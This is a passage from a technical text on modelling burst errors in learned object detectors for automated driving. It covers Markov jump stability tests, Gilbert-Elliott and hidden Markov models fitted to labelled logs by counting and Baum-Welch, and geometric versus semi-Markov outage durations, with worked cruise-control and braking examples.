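For plants with several state variables, the failure probability can matter too. A camera that measures distance but not speed needs at least two frames to determine both. If outages start so often that the filter rarely gets two frames in a row, it may never fully recover between outages. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, proved that a curve divides the possible pairs of failure and recovery probabilities into a stable region and an unstable one. In one example, three state variables each grow by 20% a step in absolute value, and the recovery probability is 0.5. The recovery condition holds comfortably, since 1.44 × 0.5 = 0.72, which is below 1. They could guarantee stability for failure probabilities up to 0.465,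 but the error diverged at 0.99.

Their other example, a two-variable plant with a recovery probability of 0.65, shows how conservative such guarantees can be. The 2007 criterion guarantees stability only for failure probabilities below 0.04, or an average loss of about 6%. A simple criterion by Wu and colleagues raises the limit to 0.22, or 25% loss, and their best one guarantees stability for any failure probability. A loop that fails a sufficient condition may therefore still be stable, so the spectral-radius test, which is exact for a jump linear system with fixed matrices, is preferable where it applies.

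### How a detector differs from a lossy link

These filters receive information about which measurements are missing. Huang and Dey give the observer full information about each loss, and Sinopoli et al. and Wu et al. let the filter use the record of arrivals. A detector's empty list does not show whether the detector missed an object or there was none to detect. A cruise control can still make a reasonable guess when a car it has followed for a minute disappears from the list, because the car is unlikely to have vanished.

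The stability test uses the matrix that applies in each mode. If the controller's gains are fixed, we can write down these matrices without assuming that the controller knows the mode. A problem arises when a designer uses the theory to choose a separate gain for each mode, because a real controller doesn't know the mode and so can't select the right gain.

A second difference is that a detector can output a wrong value where a link would output nothing. In the scalar loop, the plant alone multiplies the deviation by 1.05 and the controller subtracts 0.55 times the measured deviation. Suppose that during an outage the detector locks onto the wrong object and reports the deviation with a constant offset b. The loop then obeys

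x(k+1) = 1.05·x(k) − 0.55·(x(k) + b) = 0.5·x(k) − 0.55·b,

and it settles at x = −1.1·b within a few frames. An offset of 10 metres moves the car 11 metres from where it should be. The offset doesn't change the factor 0.5, so the stability test doesn't register it. An engineer who tests only for stability would rank a detector that confidently reports the wrong car above one that reports nothing.

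It is also a problem if the detector's errors depend on the scene, because the theory needs a mode that evolves independently of the plant. *Feasibility-Guided Safety-Aware Model Predictive Control for Jump Markov Linear Systems* (2023), for example, specifies a mode chain that depends on neither the state nor the control input. If the transition probability p_ij depends on the state x, the step from X_i(k) to X_j(k+1) involves the average of p_ij(x)·x·xᵀ. We can't compute that average from X_i(k) alone, so we can't use the recursion.

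Dropouts that depend on the state can make a loop unstable even when the average loss rate looks safe. Suppose the scalar loop loses 10% of measurements, independently, while the deviation is below 10, but loses all of them once it exceeds 10, because the car ahead is then out of the detector's range. Any deviation beyond 10 grows by 5% a frame and never recovers. A test based on the average loss from ordinary driving would still give 0.335, which indicates stability. Sinopoli and colleagues noted in 2004 that arrivals in a sensor network would be correlated over time and could also depend on the state, for instance when a tracked person moves near the edge of the network.

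### Controllers that cannot see the mode

Control theorists have studied several kinds of incomplete knowledge a controller might have of the mode. In one, the controller knows only which group of modes the current one belongs to. In another, it receives a signal that depends randomly on the mode, which *State feedback control of Markov jump linear systems with hidden-Markov mode observation* (2015) calls a hidden-Markov observation. That paper gives conditions for choosing the gains in the form of linear matrix inequalities, which are constraints that standard optimisation software can solve. The 2015 paper quoted above for the definition of stability designs a controller that gets no information about the mode. More recently, *Control of Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Lumpable Cluster Observations* (2026) treats uncertain information about groups of modes. In this literature,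 a "detector" is usually a device that detects the mode, not one that finds objects in images.

The idea of a random signal suits a perception error model well. Suppose the controller applies gain K_s when it receives signal s, and that signal s has probability c(i, s) in mode i. The squared effect of the controller in mode i is then an average over the signals, so the block for mode i in the test matrix becomes

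p_ij · Σ c(i, s) · (A_i + B·K_s) ⊗ (A_i + B·K_s), summed over the signals s,

where A_i now stands for the plant without its controller and B describes how the command affects the plant. The calculation with miss rates of 0.02 and 0.82 was a case of this. There the mode was the latent condition, the signal was whether the detector reported the object, and the controller corrected the plant only if it did.

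Designing the gains is the hard part, because each K_s has to work in every mode in which s can occur. For example, a gain that responds strongly to a detection is right in the good mode but dangerous in a mode where many detections are false.

A controller could also estimate the mode from its past measurements. The 2023 paper on predictive control does this with a standard filter that computes a probability for each mode at every step. It notes that the transition probabilities are approximate in practice, so the estimate may be wrong or may lag behind a mode switch. For a detector, this lag matters most at the start of an outage, when the controller still treats the detector's empty list as correct.

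### Misdetection and noise in a cruise control

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, applied this theory directly to learned perception. They work in continuous time. A Markov chain switches between normal perception and misdetection at given rates per second, and measurement noise enters as a Wiener process, a continuous random walk with independent Gaussian increments. Their stability condition asks for a positive definite matrix P(i) for each mode such that

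A(i)ᵀ·P(i) + P(i)·A(i) + Σ q_ij·P(j) < 0, summed over the modes j,

where A(i) includes the controller and q_ij is the rate of switching from i to j. (The diagonal entry q_ii is minus the total rate of leaving i, and "< 0" means that the matrix is negative definite.) The quantity xᵀ·P(i)·x is a kind of energy. The first two terms describe how it changes while the mode lasts, and the sum describes how it changes when the mode switches. If the condition holds, the expected energy falls whenever the deviation is large, so the mean squared deviation remains bounded despite the noise. The paper also gives an explicit bound and a method for choosing gains that make the bound small.

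The test case is a cruise control that keeps a gap of 5 metres. During a misdetection, the measured gap error is zero plus noise, but the controller still receives the relative speed. The paper justifies this by assuming that the car ahead drives at a constant speed. Misdetections last 0.25 seconds on average. They take up about 11% of the time in the easier setting and about 43% in the harder one, because they start more often there.

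The design method gives these gains:

| Mode | Gain on gap error | Gain on relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −2.61 | −1.76 |
| Misdetection | 0 | −2.52 |

During a misdetection, the controller ignores the gap and only matches the speed of the car ahead. The gap error then drifts a little and stops, whereas the deviation in the scalar loop keeps growing by 5% a frame. Long outages are therefore much less harmful than they would be if the detector lost the car ahead entirely, including its relative speed.

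The simulations compared the new controller with a standard car-following rule, a rule-based controller and a learning-based one. With rare misdetections and a steady car ahead, all four settled at the right gap. With frequent misdetections and a car ahead that kept changing speed, only the new controller did, and collisions occurred with the others about 4 and 7 seconds into the run. The comparison probably favours the new controller, because its gains switch with the true mode, which a real car can't observe. Yan and colleagues list two other limits. The model assumes known, constant switching rates and noise levels, although weather and lighting would change them, and it leaves out persistent bias.

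Their companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), works in discrete time and does include a bias, which may vary in any way within a fixed limit. Its stability condition is the discrete-time counterpart of the one above. Whether the deviation is bounded doesn't depend on the size of the bias, though the bound itself does. The simulated bias is 0.01 in each measurement, or one centimetre if distances are in metres, much less than the several metres by which a detector might misplace a car.

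The simulated outages are also short. In the companion paper, a step lasts 0.01 seconds and a misdetection ends with probability 0.3 at each step, so misdetections last about 0.03 seconds on average. Outages in the braking example last over a second. The two papers show that Markov misdetection fits into standard control design, but their simulations don't test the long outages where a hidden-state model is most needed.

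### Stability and the probability of a collision

A stability result describes the long-run average squared deviation, which can be a poor guide to a single trip. The unstable scalar loop discussed earlier has total outages and a factor of 1.0036. If it starts from a deviation of 1 at a typical moment, the average squared deviation first falls to about 0.12, because most runs start in the good condition and settle quickly. The average then grows so slowly that, at ten frames per second, it takes a minute to return to 1. This loop might be acceptable over a short manoeuvre.

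A stable loop can still be dangerous, and the bound on the mean squared deviation only weakly limits the probability of collision. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the gap error reaches 5 metres at a given moment is at most the mean squared deviation divided by 25. With the published settings for the cruise control of Yan and colleagues, the guaranteed long-run bound on the mean squared deviation is at least about 7.9, so the guarantee allows a collision probability of up to about 0.32 at any moment. The true probability is presumably much smaller, as their simulations suggest, but the theorem doesn't prove this. A safety case also needs the probability of at least one collision during a trip, which a limit for each moment doesn't give.

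Linear theory is also a poor fit for many safety functions. The braking car does nothing until the first detection and then brakes fully, and no matrix A_i describes such a rule. Whether its deviation would eventually die out is also irrelevant, because the outcome is settled within five frames. The detector with miss rates of 0.02 and 0.82 passes the stability test in the scalar loop with a factor of 0.864, yet it causes the braking car to fail in one in 39 approaches. Calculating that failure rate requires following the actual controller and the latent condition together, frame by frame, to the end of the horizon.

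## Fitting hidden Markov error models to labelled perception logs

The braking example has so far used invented values of p, r, m_G and m_B. For a real detector, the values have to come from a labelled log. This consists of a recording in which annotators have marked the objects in each frame, and the detector's output on those frames.

### From a recording to sequences of hits and misses

In each frame, a matching algorithm pairs detections with labelled objects, using each at most once and rejecting pairs that are too far apart. An unmatched labelled object is a miss, and an unmatched detection is a false alarm. The distance limit affects the error model. For example, a detection 5 metres behind a pedestrian counts as one miss and one false alarm if the limit is 2 metres, but as a hit with a large position error if the limit is 10 metres.

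Annotators usually give each object an identity number that stays the same across frames, so the detection results for one object form a sequence such as hit, hit, miss, hit. The sequence must follow the annotators' number rather than the one from the detector's own tracker, which may drop an object during an outage and give it a new number afterwards. A sequence built on the tracker's numbers would leave out the outage.

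The latent condition keeps changing while labels are missing, so deleting the unlabelled frames and joining the two ends gives the wrong transition probabilities. The transition matrix for a jump of D frames is the D-th power of the one-frame matrix T. If five frames are missing, the next labelled frame is six steps later, and with the example's parameters a condition that was bad before the gap is good at that frame with probability 0.42, rather than the one-frame value of 0.09. *On the Behavior of RObust Header Compression U-mode in Channels with Memory* (2013) uses the same power for a data stream that sends a packet only every few time slots.

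Tracks also begin and end in the middle of outages. Even if the latent condition were visible, averaging only the outages that begin and end inside a 20-frame track would give a mean length of 5.1 frames, less than half the true 11.1, because long outages rarely fit inside a track. Counting transitions avoids this bias. Each bad frame that has a next frame in its track is one trial, and r is the share of trials in which the next frame is good. An outage that continues past the end of a track still contributes its trials.

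The model needs a separate probability π of each condition at the start of a track, because many objects enter the log at long range, where the detector may well be in the bad condition more than 10% of the time.

### When the Markov state is visible

If every frame carries a tag for the condition, such as "glare" or "no glare", fitting is a matter of counting. With n_GB for the number of times a good frame precedes a bad one, and so on,

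p = n_GB / (n_GG + n_GB),  r = n_BG / (n_BG + n_BB),

and each miss rate is the share of misses among the frames with that tag. The result is only as good as the tag. One based on the height of the sun marks frames in which glare is possible, and the detector may work well in many of them.

The second case treats the detection result itself as the Markov state, so "bad" means "missed". The log shows this state in every frame, and the same counting applies, with p the share of hits that precede a miss and r the share of misses that precede a hit. This is the model with one frame of memory. Engineers often set it from the average loss rate L and the mean length B of a run of losses, with r = 1/B and p = L·r/(1 − L). A common mistake is to set p to the loss rate. The network emulator examined in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) did this with a configured loss rate of 1% and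 r at 35%, which gave a long-run loss rate of 2.78%.

In the third case the condition is truly hidden, and occasional detections split each outage into shorter runs of misses. *Relationships between Gilbert-Elliot Burst Error Model Parameters and Error Statistics* (Pieper and Voran, 2023) gives the mean length of a run of misses in the full four-parameter model as 1 divided by the probability that a hit follows a miss. In the braking example this is 2.6 frames, but outages last 11.1 frames. Setting r = 1/2.6 would make the outages about a quarter of their actual length.

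### Gilbert's three-frame statistics

Gilbert found a way to estimate a hidden condition by counting alone, for his version of the model, in which the good condition produces no errors. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld (2008), in *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services*, summarise the method. It needs the miss rate a, the probability b that a miss follows a miss, and the probability c that the middle frame of three is a miss when both outer frames are. Then

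```
1 − r = (a·c − b²) / (2·a·c − b·(a + c))
m_B   = b / (1 − r)
p     = a·r / (m_B − a)
```

The third statistic distinguishes long outages with some hits in them from short outages without any. Gilbert also suggested skipping c by fixing m_B at 0.5, which gives 1 − r = 2b. That works only if b is below 0.5. For the braking detector b is 0.618, so 1 − r would be 1.24, which is not a valid probability. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld note that, as Gilbert showed, the full method can also produce values below 0 or above 1 when the log is short.

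The method also assumes that the good condition is error-free, which is a more serious problem for detectors. With an endless log from the braking detector, the three statistics are a = 0.1, b = 0.618 and c = 0.810. The formulas give p = 0.034, r = 0.248 and m_B = 0.82, so the mean outage is 4 frames. But the detector also misses 2% of frames in clear conditions, and the method can only model those misses as extra, very short outages.

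| Method, applied to an endless log | p | r | Miss rates, good and bad | Mean outage in frames | Probability of five misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with correct condition tags | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.02 and 0.82 | 11.1 | 0.0256 |
| Gilbert's three-frame statistics | 0.034 | 0.248 | 0 and 0.82 | 4.0 | 0.0146 |
| Detection result as the Markov state | 0.042 | 0.382 | 0 and 1 | 2.6 | 0.0146 |

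The last two rows have the same value for five misses because in both models misses occur only in the bad condition, so every further miss has the same probability b. A better fit has to allow misses in both conditions.

### The likelihood of a track

The standard approach is to look for the parameters that make the log most probable. For given parameters, the forward recursion computes the probability of one track. It is the calculation that gave 0.0256 for five misses, extended to any mixture of hits and misses:

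```
f(1, i)   = π(i) · e(i, x(1))
f(t+1, j) = e(j, x(t+1)) · Σ f(t, i) · T(i, j)     summed over i
```

Here x(t) is the result in frame t, and e(i, x) is the probability of that result in condition i, which is m_i for a miss and 1 − m_i for a hit. For a frame without a label, e is 1 in both conditions, so the recursion applies only the transition probabilities. The quantity f(t, i) is the joint probability of condition i in frame t and all the results up to and including that frame. Summing f over the conditions in the last frame gives the likelihood of the track, and multiplying over tracks gives the likelihood of the log.

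A track of 1,000 frames has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of conditions, but the recursion needs only a few multiplications per frame. The values of f soon become too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so programs divide them by their sum at each frame. Adding the logarithms of those sums gives the logarithm of the likelihood.

Take a track of five frames with the results hit, miss, miss, hit, miss, and use the example's parameters with π = (0.9, 0.1):

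| Frame | Result | f, good | f, bad | Probability of bad, given the frames so far | Probability of bad, given the whole track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 0.88200 | 0.01800 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 2 | miss | 0.01750 | 0.02066 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 3 | miss | 0.00038 | 0.01556 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 4 | hit | 0.00174 | 0.00255 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 5 | miss | 0.00004 | 0.00192 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The likelihood of the track is 0.001956, the sum of the two values in the last row. Given only the first four frames, the probability of an outage in frame 4 is 0.59, despite the hit. The miss in frame 5 raises this probability to 0.98, since one hit inside a long outage is more likely than two separate outages. The hit in frame 1 probably belongs to the outage too. Otherwise the outage would have begun between frames 1 and 2, and a good frame is followed by an outage only one time in a hundred.

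### Baum–Welch re-estimation

The last column of the table uses later frames as well as earlier ones, which requires a second recursion that runs from the end of the track:

```
g(last, i) = 1
g(t, i)    = Σ T(i, j) · e(j, x(t+1)) · g(t+1, j)     summed over j
```

This is the probability of everything after frame t, given condition i in frame t. For frame 4 it is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.82 = 0.028 for good and 0.748 for bad. With L for the likelihood of the track, the probability of condition i in frame t is

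w(t, i) = f(t, i)·g(t, i) / L,

and the probability of a move from i to j between frames t and t + 1 is

u(t, i, j) = f(t, i)·T(i, j)·e(j, x(t+1))·g(t+1, j) / L.

The Baum–Welch algorithm uses these probabilities as fractional counts. A frame that is bad with probability 0.64 counts as 0.64 of a bad frame and 0.36 of a good one, and the counting formulas for tagged data then apply unchanged:

```
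new p    = Σ u(t, G, B) / Σ w(t, G)         over all frames but the last of each track
new r    = Σ u(t, B, G) / Σ w(t, B)         likewise
new m_i  = Σ w(t, i) over misses / Σ w(t, i) over all frames
new π(i) = average of w(1, i) over the tracks
```

The sums run over all tracks. The algorithm then recomputes f, g, w and u with the new parameters, updates the parameters again, and repeats until the likelihood hardly changes.

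To illustrate one complete pass, suppose the log consists of the track above and nine others of five hits each. The fractional counts contain 0.387 moves from good to bad out of 36.4 good frames with a successor, so the new p is 0.0106. They contain 0.048 moves from bad to good out of 3.63 such bad frames, so the new r is 0.013. The bad condition accounts for 2.96 misses in 4.63 frames, so m_B = 0.64, and the good condition accounts for 0.04 misses in 45.4 frames, so m_G = 0.0009. The share of tracks that start in the bad condition falls from 0.1 to 0.066. The log-likelihood rises from −8.41 to −6.77.

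After this pass, the parameters fit the fifty frames better, but they imply a mean outage of 76 frames even though each track is only five frames long. The log contains one outage, which had probably not ended when its track did, so the data provide almost no evidence about r.

### Local optima, swapped labels and missing information

Baum and his colleagues proved that each pass of the algorithm either raises the likelihood or leaves the parameters at a critical point. *Finite State Markov Modeling of Fading Channels Towards Decoding of LDPC Codes* (2019) uses this result to estimate a channel while it is in use. The critical point may be only a local maximum, so the usual practice is to run the algorithm from perhaps twenty starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

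If m_G and m_B start equal and π is the stationary distribution, the results give no information about the condition, so every frame gets the same split between good and bad. Both miss rates then move to the overall average, and the algorithm never leaves the independent error model. A parameter that starts at exactly zero also stays at zero, because its fractional count is always zero. Starting with m_G = 0 therefore fits Gilbert's restricted version. According to Haßlinger and Hohlfeld, fitting this version by Baum–Welch works better than the three-frame formulas when the log is short.

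The likelihood doesn't change if the two conditions swap names, with p exchanged for r and m_G for m_B, so the outages may be labelled "bad" in one run and "good" in the next. Pieper and Voran prevent this by requiring a higher error rate in the bad condition. The swap is a problem when averaging parameters over several fits, because mixing swapped and unswapped results can give a miss rate of 0.42 in both conditions, which is wrong for both.

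No amount of data can recover the parameters in the two special cases where the model reduces to independent errors, because the log then determines only the average miss rate. If m_G = m_B, all values of p and r fit equally well. If p + r = 1, a rare condition with a high miss rate is indistinguishable from a common one with a moderate rate. Real detectors seldom match either case exactly, but near them the likelihood is almost flat in some directions, and fits from different starting points return very different parameters with nearly the same likelihood.

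A less obvious gap concerns fits that use only correlations. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld derived a formula for how much the number of lost packets varies between windows of N packets, and fitted the model by matching this variability for windows of 1 to 100,000 packets. They tested it on loss patterns computed from recorded Deutsche Telekom traffic and got a fairly close match. But the variability depends only on the average loss rate and the correlations, which in turn depend on three quantities: m, C and the decay factor 1 − p − r. The four-parameter model has one parameter more, so the fit can't determine all of them. These three detectors have the same 10% miss rate and the same correlation between misses at every distance:

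| Share of bad frames | p | r | Miss rates, good and bad | Probability of five misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.008 | 0.092 | 0.029 and 0.914 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.020 and 0.820 | 0.026 |
| 14% | 0.014 | 0.086 | 0.003 and 0.695 | 0.016 |

For the braking car, the riskiest model that matches the measured correlations is more than twice as dangerous as the safest. Close agreement with those correlations is therefore weak evidence that a model gets long runs of errors right. The likelihood can distinguish these models because it also depends on all patterns of three or more frames.

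The number of conditions also has to be chosen. A model with K conditions has K² transition probabilities and miss rates to estimate, so going from two conditions to three raises the count from 4 to 9. Adding a condition can't lower the maximum likelihood, so the comparison needs a penalty for extra parameters. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common choice, the log-likelihood must rise by half the logarithm of the sample size per extra parameter, or about 25 for the third condition with 20,000 frames. The textbook significance test doesn't apply, because if the third condition doesn't exist, its transition probabilities have no true values. *Gilbert-Elliot Model Software Tools* (Voran, 2022) provides code that estimates whether the two-, three- or four-parameter version of the two-condition model most likely produced a given error sequence. Comparing the candidates on data not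 used in the fit is a stronger check.

### Outages are the sample

At ten frames per second, a log of 20,000 frames covers only 33 minutes. With the example's parameters, about 18,000 of those frames are good, and one in a hundred good frames starts an outage, so the log contains about 180 outages.

If the condition were visible, we could estimate r by dividing the number of exits by the roughly 2,000 bad frames. The standard error would be √(0.09 × 0.91 / 2,000) = 0.0064, or 7% of r. This relative error equals √(0.91 / 180), where 180 is the number of outages, so the precision depends on how many outages the log contains. The relative error of p is about the same. Estimating r to within 1% would take about 9,100 outages, or a million frames. Because the condition is hidden, the actual estimates will be less precise than this.

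Even if the other parameters are known exactly, the probability of five misses ranges from 0.021 to 0.031 as r varies within two standard errors of its estimate. An interval model can include this uncertainty in the verification.

The two miss rates are easier to estimate, because each bad frame provides a fresh draw. With 2,000 visible bad frames, the standard error of m_B would be about 1% of its value. The average miss rate m is harder to estimate than it looks, because a few extra outages shift it noticeably. The formula of Haßlinger and Hohlfeld gives m a relative standard error of 7.5% over 20,000 frames, compared with 2.1% if misses were independent. The log therefore gives as precise an estimate of m as 1,600 independent frames would.

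Several tracks can share one outage. If low sun hides six pedestrians from the camera at once, the log contains six sequences but only one independent event. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole drives, because resampling individual tracks would count that event six times.

### The Perception Error Model study

The designers of the 2020 car-following simulations wrote their error models by hand. The same group later fitted one to public data in *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023), to test an automated vehicle in simulation without simulating its sensors. A perception error model (PEM) takes the true list of surrounding objects and returns the list that the vehicle would have perceived.

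They collected data by replaying nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Each 20-second scene is labelled twice a second, which gives about 40 labelled frames. They allowed a detection to match a labelled object up to 10 metres away, and warn that any such choice changes the resulting model.

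They then divided the space around the car into cells of 30 degrees by 10 metres, and each cell into the four visibility levels that nuScenes assigns to objects, from mostly hidden to almost fully visible. For each combination they fitted a two-state chain in which an object is either detected or not. They call the result a hidden Markov model with Gaussian outputs, because a detected object also gets a random error in its distance and angle. But the state is visible in the data, as they point out themselves, and they estimate the chain by counting. The probability of moving from state k to state l is

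A(k, l) = n(k, l) / Σ n(k, m), summed over both states m,

where n counts the transitions of objects in that cell at that visibility. This is the second of the three cases above, with a separate chain for each place and degree of occlusion. The visibility level does some of the work of a latent condition, since an object that stays hidden behind a van keeps its high miss rate. Glare has no such label, and only the previous detection result carries information about it.

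Each combination needs seven parameters, two for the chain and five for the position errors. A grid reaching 100 metres would have 480 combinations and 3,360 parameters, many of them with few observations. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore smooth the estimates over space with a conditional autoregressive model. The prior mean for each parameter is the average over neighbouring cells at the same visibility. In a cell with many observations, the data outweigh the prior, while an empty cell takes its neighbours' average. This smoothing is sensible where reliability changes gradually with distance, but it may blur a real jump at the edge of a camera's field of view if the data there are sparse.

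The group fitted three versions of the model, one from camera data, one from lidar (laser scanner) data, and one from camera, lidar and radar data combined. They connected each version to a driving simulator in which Apollo drove the car, and ran each of three scenarios 500 times. In the first, a pedestrian steps into the road, in the second, the car comes up behind a slower vehicle, and the third combines the two. They considered a run as serious as a collision if the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle.

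| Sensors | Pedestrian | Slower vehicle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For objects straight ahead, the camera's detection rate fell more slowly with distance than the other two setups' rates did, so ranking the setups by long-range detection rate would have put the camera first, although it was the most dangerous. The camera did poorly with the pedestrian because its large position errors kept the car from recognising that it was on a collision course. It detected the pedestrian about as often as the other setups did. The car did better in the combined scenario than with the pedestrian alone because two potential obstacles made it drive more slowly.

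The study gives good evidence that perception errors fitted to a log can drive a closed-loop simulation and change the ranking of sensors, but little evidence about bursts. Piazzoni and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with independent errors at the same rates, so the chain's contribution is unknown. Zero near-collisions in 500 runs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and the effect of rare long outages would fall in that range. The study didn't compare the fitted model or the simulated car with a physical vehicle, and Piazzoni and colleagues say that proper validation would need physical tests.

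Their model produces no false alarms because it only changes or deletes objects that exist. According to *EMPERROR* (2024), models that draw errors object by object also can't reproduce errors that depend on the rest of the scene, such as two detections of the same car.

### From the label rate to the controller's rate

When logs are labelled twice a second, a fitted transition probability applies to a half-second step, but a controller may run ten times a second. The study mentions no conversion between the two time steps, and the difference is large enough to matter.

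If n controller frames pass between labels, the matrix fitted to the labels is the n-th power of the one-frame matrix, so the conversion is an n-th root. For two conditions it needs no matrix software. The share of bad frames q stays the same, and the decay factor λ = 1 − p − r becomes its n-th root:

p_new = q·(1 − λ^(1/n)),  r_new = (1 − q)·(1 − λ^(1/n)).

At ten frames per second, the braking detector has p = 0.01 and r = 0.09. Sampled twice a second, it has p = 0.041 and r = 0.369, with λ = 0.9⁵ = 0.590. The fifth root of 0.590 is 0.9, the per-frame λ, and from it the formulas return the original p and r.

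This works because the latent condition really is a Markov chain. The detection result of the same detector isn't one, and the root goes wrong if a fit treats it as one. A tenth of a second after a miss, the detector misses again with probability 0.618. A chain of detection results fitted to the half-second labels and then converted puts this probability at 0.84, because the root assumes that detections change state slowly and smoothly. It has no room for a detector that flickers from frame to frame within an outage. The probability of five misses in five consecutive controller frames, which is truly 0.0256, comes out as follows:

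| Model fitted to half-second labels | Used without conversion | Converted to ten frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden condition, miss rates 0.02 and 0.82 | 0.0061 | 0.0256 |
| Detection result as the Markov state | 0.0038 | 0.050 |

Without conversion, both models understate the risk at least fourfold. After conversion, the hidden model gives the correct risk and the detection chain overstates it twofold. The detection chain would be more accurate for a perception system that smooths its output over time, because such a system flickers less.

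Slow labels also make short outages hard to detect. If λ were 0.5 per controller frame, only 3% of the excess would remain after half a second, too little to distinguish from sampling error. A negative estimate of λ has no meaningful root. When a log has fast detections and slow labels, it is better to interpolate each object's position between labels and score the detector on every frame. The fit then runs at the controller's rate from the start, and the interpolation error only has to stay well below the matching distance.

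## How long outages last: geometric and semi-Markov durations

Fitting r to a log sets both the mean outage length and the proportion of outages that last five, fifty or five hundred frames, because dwell times in a Markov state are always geometrically distributed.

### What a constant leaving rate implies

In the two-condition model, an outage ends with the same probability r in every frame, so its dwell time D is geometric and exceeds n frames with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.09, an outage that has already lasted a hundred frames continues for another 11.1 frames on average, the same as a new outage. The most likely length is always a single frame, whatever r is.

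Few causes of misses have the constant probability of ending that a geometric duration assumes. A car that drives through a 300-metre tunnel at 20 metres per second spends 15 seconds in the dark, or 150 frames at ten frames per second. The probability that it leaves in the next frame is close to zero for the first 14 seconds and close to one soon after. A parked van hides a pedestrian for a time that depends on the van's length and the car's speed. Low sun may flash between buildings for a few frames at a time or shine into the lens for minutes on a straight road.

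A log usually contains outages from all of these causes. Even if each cause had geometric durations, the pooled durations would not be geometric, because an outage that has already lasted a long time probably has a long-lasting cause. Pooling therefore makes the leaving rate fall as an outage goes on, whereas the rate rises for a single cause whose outages have a predictable length.

Buildings and trees block a moving vehicle's view of a satellite much as they block a camera's view of a pedestrian, and radio engineers have measured how long these blockages last. *Semi-Markov multistate modeling of the land mobile propagation channel for geostationary satellites* reports that the blocked and shadowed stretches in a measurement campaign had lognormal durations (the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve) and that open stretches followed a power law, so neither distribution was geometric.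 There is less evidence for detectors. The simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* varied the mean dwell time up to 10 seconds but drew every gap from a two-state Markov chain, so they didn't test the shape of the distribution.

### Three detectors with the same mean outage

Suppose 90% of outages are short, with a geometric length of mean 5 frames, and 10% are long, with a geometric length of mean 66 frames. The overall mean is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 66 = 11.1 frames, the same as before. The probability that an outage outlasts 50 frames is

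0.9 × 0.8⁵⁰ + 0.1 × (65/66)⁵⁰ = 0.047,

compared with 0.91⁵⁰ = 0.009 for the single geometric distribution. For contrast, take a detector whose outages pass through three stages in sequence, each of which ends with probability 0.27 per frame. Its mean outage is also 11.1 frames, but the lengths vary much less.

All three detectors in the table have mean good spells of 100 frames and miss rates of 0.02 and 0.82. The last two rows give the probability that a window starting at a typical moment contains only misses.

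| | Three stages | Geometric | Short and long mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of outage length, in frames | 5.5 | 10.6 | 28.0 |
| Leaving rate in the 1st frame of an outage | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Leaving rate in the 10th frame | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Leaving rate in the 50th frame | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Outage outlasts 10 frames | 47% | 39% | 18% |
| Outage outlasts 50 frames | 0.003% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
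| Five misses in five frames | 0.0240 | 0.0256 | 0.0270 |
| Fourteen misses in fourteen frames | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | 0.0032 |

The braking car's failure probability hardly changes, because five frames is short compared with a typical outage. The geometric assumption is good enough for this car.

In the scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which uses a different system, a car approaches a stopped car. The approaching car's tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash, so fourteen frames is a realistic figure for that system. Over fourteen frames, the mixture is 1.7 times as dangerous as the geometric model and four times as dangerous as the three-stage one.

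The shape of the duration distribution matters most in the stability test. The scalar loop that loses every measurement during an outage is barely unstable with geometric outages, because 0.91 × 1.1025 is slightly above 1. With three stages the corresponding product is 0.73 × 1.1025 = 0.80, and the loop is stable. With the mixture it is (65/66) × 1.1025 = 1.086, so the mean squared deviation eventually grows by at least 8.6% per frame.

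### Finding the problem in a log

If the log showed the latent condition, the geometric model would be easy to check. For each age n, we would take the outages that reached their n-th frame and have a labelled next frame, and compute the share that ended at frame n. A share that stays constant with age would support the model. The survival curve, which plots the fraction of outages that last longer than n frames, gives the same information. On a logarithmic scale, it is straight if durations are geometric and bends upwards if they follow a mixture.

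Outages cut off by the end of a track still count, as they do in estimating r, but an outage already under way when the track began has to be left out because its age is unknown. Tracks of 40 frames provide no data on ages above 40 frames.

The 20,000-frame log from the fitting example contains about 180 outages. Between one and two of these would last more than 50 frames if durations were geometric, compared with about eight under the mixture. If the condition were visible, half an hour of driving would often be enough to tell the two distributions apart.

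Outages are hidden, so engineers have to estimate their lengths from the detection log. Runs of misses are a poor estimate because chance hits during an outage split it into shorter runs. A better method is to fit an ordinary HMM and decode the log with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of conditions. The lengths of the decoded outages then give a rough survival curve, with errors for both short and long outages. The algorithm misses one-frame outages because an isolated miss is more likely to have occurred in clear conditions. With the example's parameters, it also splits a long outage in two if the outage contains four hits in a row.

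The correlation between misses needs no decoding. In the two-condition Markov model it shrinks by the same factor in every frame, so it too is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For the mixture it starts at the same value and then levels off:

| Frames apart | Geometric outages | Short and long mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.16 between misses five seconds apart is notable, but it is not enough to identify the cause. A lens that is dirty for whole drives would produce the same plateau.

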